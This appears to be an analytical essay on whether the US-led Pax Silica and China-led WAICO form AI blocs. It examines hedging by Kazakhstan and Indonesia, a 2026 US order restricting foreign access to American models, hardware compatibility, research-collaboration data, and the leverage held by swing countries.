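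China's influence over Kazakhstan comes mostly from outside AI. China is a neighbour, and local officials say its direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. So Kazakhstan might well accept some damage to its AI plans to stay on good terms with Beijing, which a map of AI ties alone would not show.

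Alekeyev (2026), in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, argues that Kazakhstan is using its position fairly cleverly. He borrows the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the ability to set the framework in which others must operate. Kazakhstan can't change who makes the chips, but it has more influence over the rules and institutions for AI, which are still forming. It offers Washington a platform for promoting American norms, and Beijing its presence in Chinese-led institutions. On 6 November it also hosted Central Asian leaders and the King of Jordan for a meeting on AI security. It is hard to say whether this activity gets Kazakhstan anything it wouldn't otherwise have had.

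### Indonesia

Indonesia is a founding member of WAICO but hasn't joined Pax Silica. Two days after Indonesia signed on to WAICO, its coordinating economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said there was room for both Chinese and US initiatives (Antara News, *Indonesia sees room for both China and US AI initiatives*, 2026). The government has kept to that position, according to Indra and Tasyarani's *Indonesia walks AI tightrope between China, US* (2026).

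Some analysts have warned that joining WAICO could limit Indonesia's access to American models and proprietary technology (Yuniar, 2026, *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*).

Indonesia is hedging differently from Kazakhstan. It has joined China's organisation and hopes to keep buying from American companies. Washington would find it harder to punish Indonesia by exclusion, because Indonesia has no Pax Silica membership to lose. To do serious harm, Washington would have to restrict chips, models or investment, which would also hurt the American companies that supply them.

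### Warnings without expulsions

In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they couldn't belong to both camps. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the officials wrote. They said a country couldn't combine a commitment to the Pax Silica declaration with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. An official told Reuters the aim was to make clear that countries "can't have it both ways" (*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026)).

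*The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the draft as an ultimatum, but the State Department had not sent it by 9 November, when Alekeyev wrote. In October the department instead told the Associated Press that a country "substantively engaging" in rival plans for "super intelligence" (the Trump administration's term for AI) could not also count as a trusted member of Pax Silica.

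That is slightly softer than the draft, which objected to membership itself. A country could perhaps stay in WAICO, attend few of its meetings, and claim it isn't engaging substantively. The vagueness also helps Washington, which can threaten Kazakhstan without having to expel a supplier of critical minerals.

Neither side appears to have penalised anyone for joining the other's organisation. In November, Kazakhstan was still in both groups and working with both governments. Firebird's local company signed a further agreement for the Ekibastuz project on 2 October, seven weeks after the draft letter leaked.

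Washington is much stricter about chips. The UAE had to cut its AI ties with China to get better access to American chips, and the November rule on overseas data centres will restrict chips that serve Chinese companies. A government can apparently sign China's agreement on AI governance and keep its American chips, but a data centre that takes Chinese tenants might not get any more. On the evidence so far, the punishment test shows loose ties in diplomacy and fairly tight ones in hardware.

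China has less to withhold because its most popular AI exports are open-weight models, which it can't take back. However, Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to some leading Chinese models, according to the same Reuters report. Such limits would make Chinese models less reliable for countries that use them as insurance against American restrictions.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Even close US allies can lose access to American models quickly. Anthropic announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the more limited public version (Phillips-Robins and colleagues). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

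The administration also intervened in OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write in one passage that it "appeared to strong-arm" OpenAI into limiting access, which would be informal pressure, and in another that it barred the company from releasing the model publicly, which would be an order. OpenAI complied in either case. The government later lifted the restrictions on both companies.

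Foreign users had no say in this. A ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would have had to wait or switch to another model.

The cut-off applied to all foreigners, whichever groups their countries belonged to. It is often cited as evidence of blocs, but it was not a punishment for dealing with China. British users lost access even though Britain had joined Pax Silica as a founding member six months earlier, and the declaration's signatories had promised to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. In a tight bloc, one would expect the leader to reward its allies' loyalty by treating them better than outsiders.

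Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect something closer to that if AI keeps advancing quickly and the American lead grows. American allies and companies might then lobby for tiers of access, with allied government agencies in a higher tier than the general public. Countries whose tier depended on Washington would have a strong reason to avoid offending it. Mythos's fifteen partner countries were the beginnings of such a system, but the June order overrode it.

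The episode also counts against the view that companies matter more than states. Anthropic had decided to share its model with foreign governments, and the American government reversed that decision within two weeks. But the order ended up cutting off American users too, so a government that wanted to block foreign access regularly would need companies to check users' identities first.

Allied governments still joined American-led cooperation. The European Commission, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in the same month, and Italy followed in July. They had presumably been planning to sign for some time, so their signing isn't evidence that they approved. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe governments as scrambling to respond to their dependence, with some trying to build their own models and others looking for a chokepoint that would give them leverage.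 Neither response requires a country to move closer to China, but the quickest safeguard does involve Chinese technology, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

### Compatibility and the cost of switching

Chinese and American AI products work together quite well. Most Chinese open-weight models run on Nvidia chips, and many Chinese developers' online services accept requests in OpenAI's format. On a marketplace such as OpenRouter, a developer can often switch from an American model to a Chinese one by changing a line of code. The new model may respond differently, so a careful developer would still test it.

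Chips are less interchangeable because programmers have spent almost two decades writing software for Nvidia's processors, and much of it must be rewritten to run on Huawei's. Developers can train large models on Chinese chips, as Meituan did with LongCat 2.0, but a foreign government with few engineers may not want to try.

Monitoring could make the hardware harder to mix. G42, the Emirati AI company, has proposed a system that would use cryptography to show continuously where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It presented the system as a blueprint for other Pax Silica partners (Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*). A data centre monitored this way could hardly rent American chips to a Chinese company unnoticed. If Washington made such systems a condition of supply, American and Chinese technology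 would still be compatible, but many buyers would lose the freedom to serve customers from both sides.

Switching to a Chinese supplier is also cheaper for models than for chips. Kazakhstan could rebuild KazLLM on a Chinese model fairly cheaply by repeating the fine-tuning, but moving Ekibastuz to Chinese hardware would mean finding a new supplier for a $10 billion project.

The main obstacle to switching to Chinese chips is China's small output rather than differences in technical standards. Data centres replace their chips every few years, so a country could change supplier then, but at present only the American side can meet its needs. If Huawei produces far more chips, many countries will find it easier to leave the American side or bargain with it. Huawei's shortage of memory suggests that its output won't rise that much soon.

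### Research ties

The most systematic evidence on countries' ties to the US and China in AI comes from academic papers. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examined nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, and 1.2 million other papers that cited them. For each year, it counted how many papers researchers from each pair of countries wrote together and how often they cited each other.

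Raw counts of co-authored papers mostly show which countries publish a lot. In 2021, for example, researchers in Italy and France co-wrote 198 AI papers, while those in Tunisia and France co-wrote 52. But France accounted for about 15 per cent of Tunisia's international collaborations and 5 per cent of Italy's, so the tie mattered more to Tunisia.

Gallo and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model of what the network would look like if countries had no preferences. The model keeps each country's number of partners and total volume of collaboration the same on average, but otherwise distributes the links at random. They then calculated a z-score for each pair:

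z = (observed links − expected links) / standard deviation of the random links

A collaboration counted as significant if its average z-score for 2017 to 2021 was above 2. By that standard, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries across several continents, and China had them with 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Pakistan. The tie between the United States and China was not significant.

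A z-score can fall while cooperation grows. Suppose two countries write 130 papers together when the model's prediction is 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Their z-score is 3. If they later write 420 when the prediction is 400, with a standard deviation of 20, their z-score falls to 1, even though their joint output has more than tripled. The z-scores between the United States and China fell in this way. Collaboration and mutual citation between the two countries grew in absolute terms after 2000, but much less than expected from the growth of their research.

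Gallo and colleagues also sorted the 30 most productive countries by how their ties with the United States and China had changed since 2000. The United Kingdom and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. A large group moved closer to China, and five of them (India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan) also moved away from the United States.

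These movements match the two organisations' memberships rather badly.

| Country | Change in research ties, 2000–2021 | Organisation joined |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Towards the US, away from China | Pax Silica |
| Germany | Towards the US, away from China | Pax Silica |
| Japan | Towards both | Pax Silica |
| Israel | Towards both | Pax Silica |
| South Korea | Towards China, away from the US | Pax Silica |
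| Singapore | Towards China, away from the US | Pax Silica |
| India | Towards China, away from the US | Pax Silica |
| Brazil | Towards China | WAICO |
| Russia | Towards China | WAICO |

Of Pax Silica's six founders other than the United States, only Britain had moved solely towards American research, and two had moved away from it. South Korea and Singapore were among the first to join this American-led group, which they would probably not have done if governments and researchers belonged to the same blocs.

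The countries moving towards China may still have stronger ties with the United States. India's collaboration with American researchers, for instance, was still significant after a steep fall. Gallo and colleagues suggest that India may be becoming a centre of AI research in its own right, which would weaken its relative ties to any one partner. Some results also depend on the method. Australia and Spain appear to move towards both the United States and China in one analysis but are in the group moving towards China in another.

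A bigger limitation is that the AI papers end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the main American controls on AI chips, and well before either organisation existed. Leading companies also publish less than they used to. The study is good evidence that alignment in research was mixed when the present rivalry began, but researchers may have divided more sharply since.

### Votes and signatures

Votes at the United Nations are weak evidence about AI blocs, because members have usually adopted AI resolutions by consensus. In 2024 the General Assembly passed an American-led resolution on safe AI and a Chinese-led one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Each had more than 120 co-sponsors, and the United States and China co-sponsored each other's texts.

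Summit declarations are somewhat more revealing. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, France, Germany, India and Japan, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused to sign, and only the United Kingdom, whose researchers have also moved towards the United States, did the same. Most American allies therefore signed the same text as China.

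The American government has since become more openly hostile to global rules. At the India summit in February 2026, its delegation rejected global governance of AI and promoted American exports as a route to "real AI sovereignty" (The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). This makes it easier for China to present itself as the defender of international cooperation, and the UN Secretary-General's presence at the WAICO ceremony also helped.

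The UN also has a forum on AI, open to all member states, which will hold a second session in New York in May 2027 (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The forum roughly fits Kaplan's loose bipolar system, which included a universal organisation with a limited role. It gives uncommitted countries somewhere to discuss AI without joining either side, but it can't supply them with chips or models.

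### Ties between the two leaders

A tight division would also cut most links between the United States and China. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union traded very little, and neither built its most advanced technology with the other's components. American and Chinese AI developers are much more closely linked.

Nvidia sold licensed chips in China in 2026, and American chipmakers use Chinese minerals and equipment. American companies adapt Chinese open-weight models, and many of the top AI researchers at American institutions studied in China.

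These links make it harder for Washington to demand loyalty from other countries. It approved large chip sales to Chinese companies in the first five months of 2026, and by August its diplomats were drafting a letter telling partners to choose a side. Kazakhstan can reasonably ask why it is disloyal to sign an agreement in Shanghai when Washington allows H200 chips to be sold to China. American officials could reply that they decide case by case which chips China can buy, whereas WAICO exists to advance a rival plan for AI.

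The United States and China are separating, though, faster than other countries are taking sides. Nvidia stopped the licensed shipments in November, around the time Washington moved to restrict rented chips. American developers have also become better at blocking distillation. None of this requires third countries to choose, but it removes some of their opportunities to work with both. A Malaysian data centre, for example, could once profit from serving Chinese clients with American chips.

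### How much leverage swing countries have

The Kazakh scholar and former diplomat Dana Masalimova told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging". Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks the rivalry gives some countries power. He argues that Washington already has a strong network of allies, while Beijing has to court third countries to build an alternative, so "swing countries" that could side with either can ask for more.

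Kazakhstan's experience partly supports Chan. Within about a month, it got plans for a $10 billion data centre from one side and a place of honour from the other. But both sides already wanted its critical minerals, cheap electricity and location between China and Russia before it joined either organisation. A country without comparable assets could join both and get very little from either.

A swing country's leverage also depends on whether it can credibly threaten to switch suppliers. It can do so for models, because good alternatives are available and switching is easy. The threat is much weaker for chips, because China can't yet supply enough of them. Masalimova herself calls Kazakhstan's position "very precarious". Kazakhstan can probably bargain over investment terms and how much it takes part in WAICO, but it would have few alternatives if Washington made export licences conditional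 on its leaving WAICO.

American officials have not yet used that option, perhaps because it could backfire. If they forced Kazakhstan out of WAICO, other governments might conclude that buying American chips means giving up an independent foreign policy, and would have more reason to wait for Chinese chips. But if officials do nothing, the State Department's warnings will lose their force, and countries such as Indonesia will have less reason to hesitate to deal with both sides.

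The Ekibastuz site in Kazakhstan needs tens of thousands of advanced American processors to meet its 2027 target. Whether they arrive should show which risk Washington prefers to take. If they arrive while Kazakhstan is still an active member of WAICO, China's organisation, other governments will know they can join it and still buy American chips.
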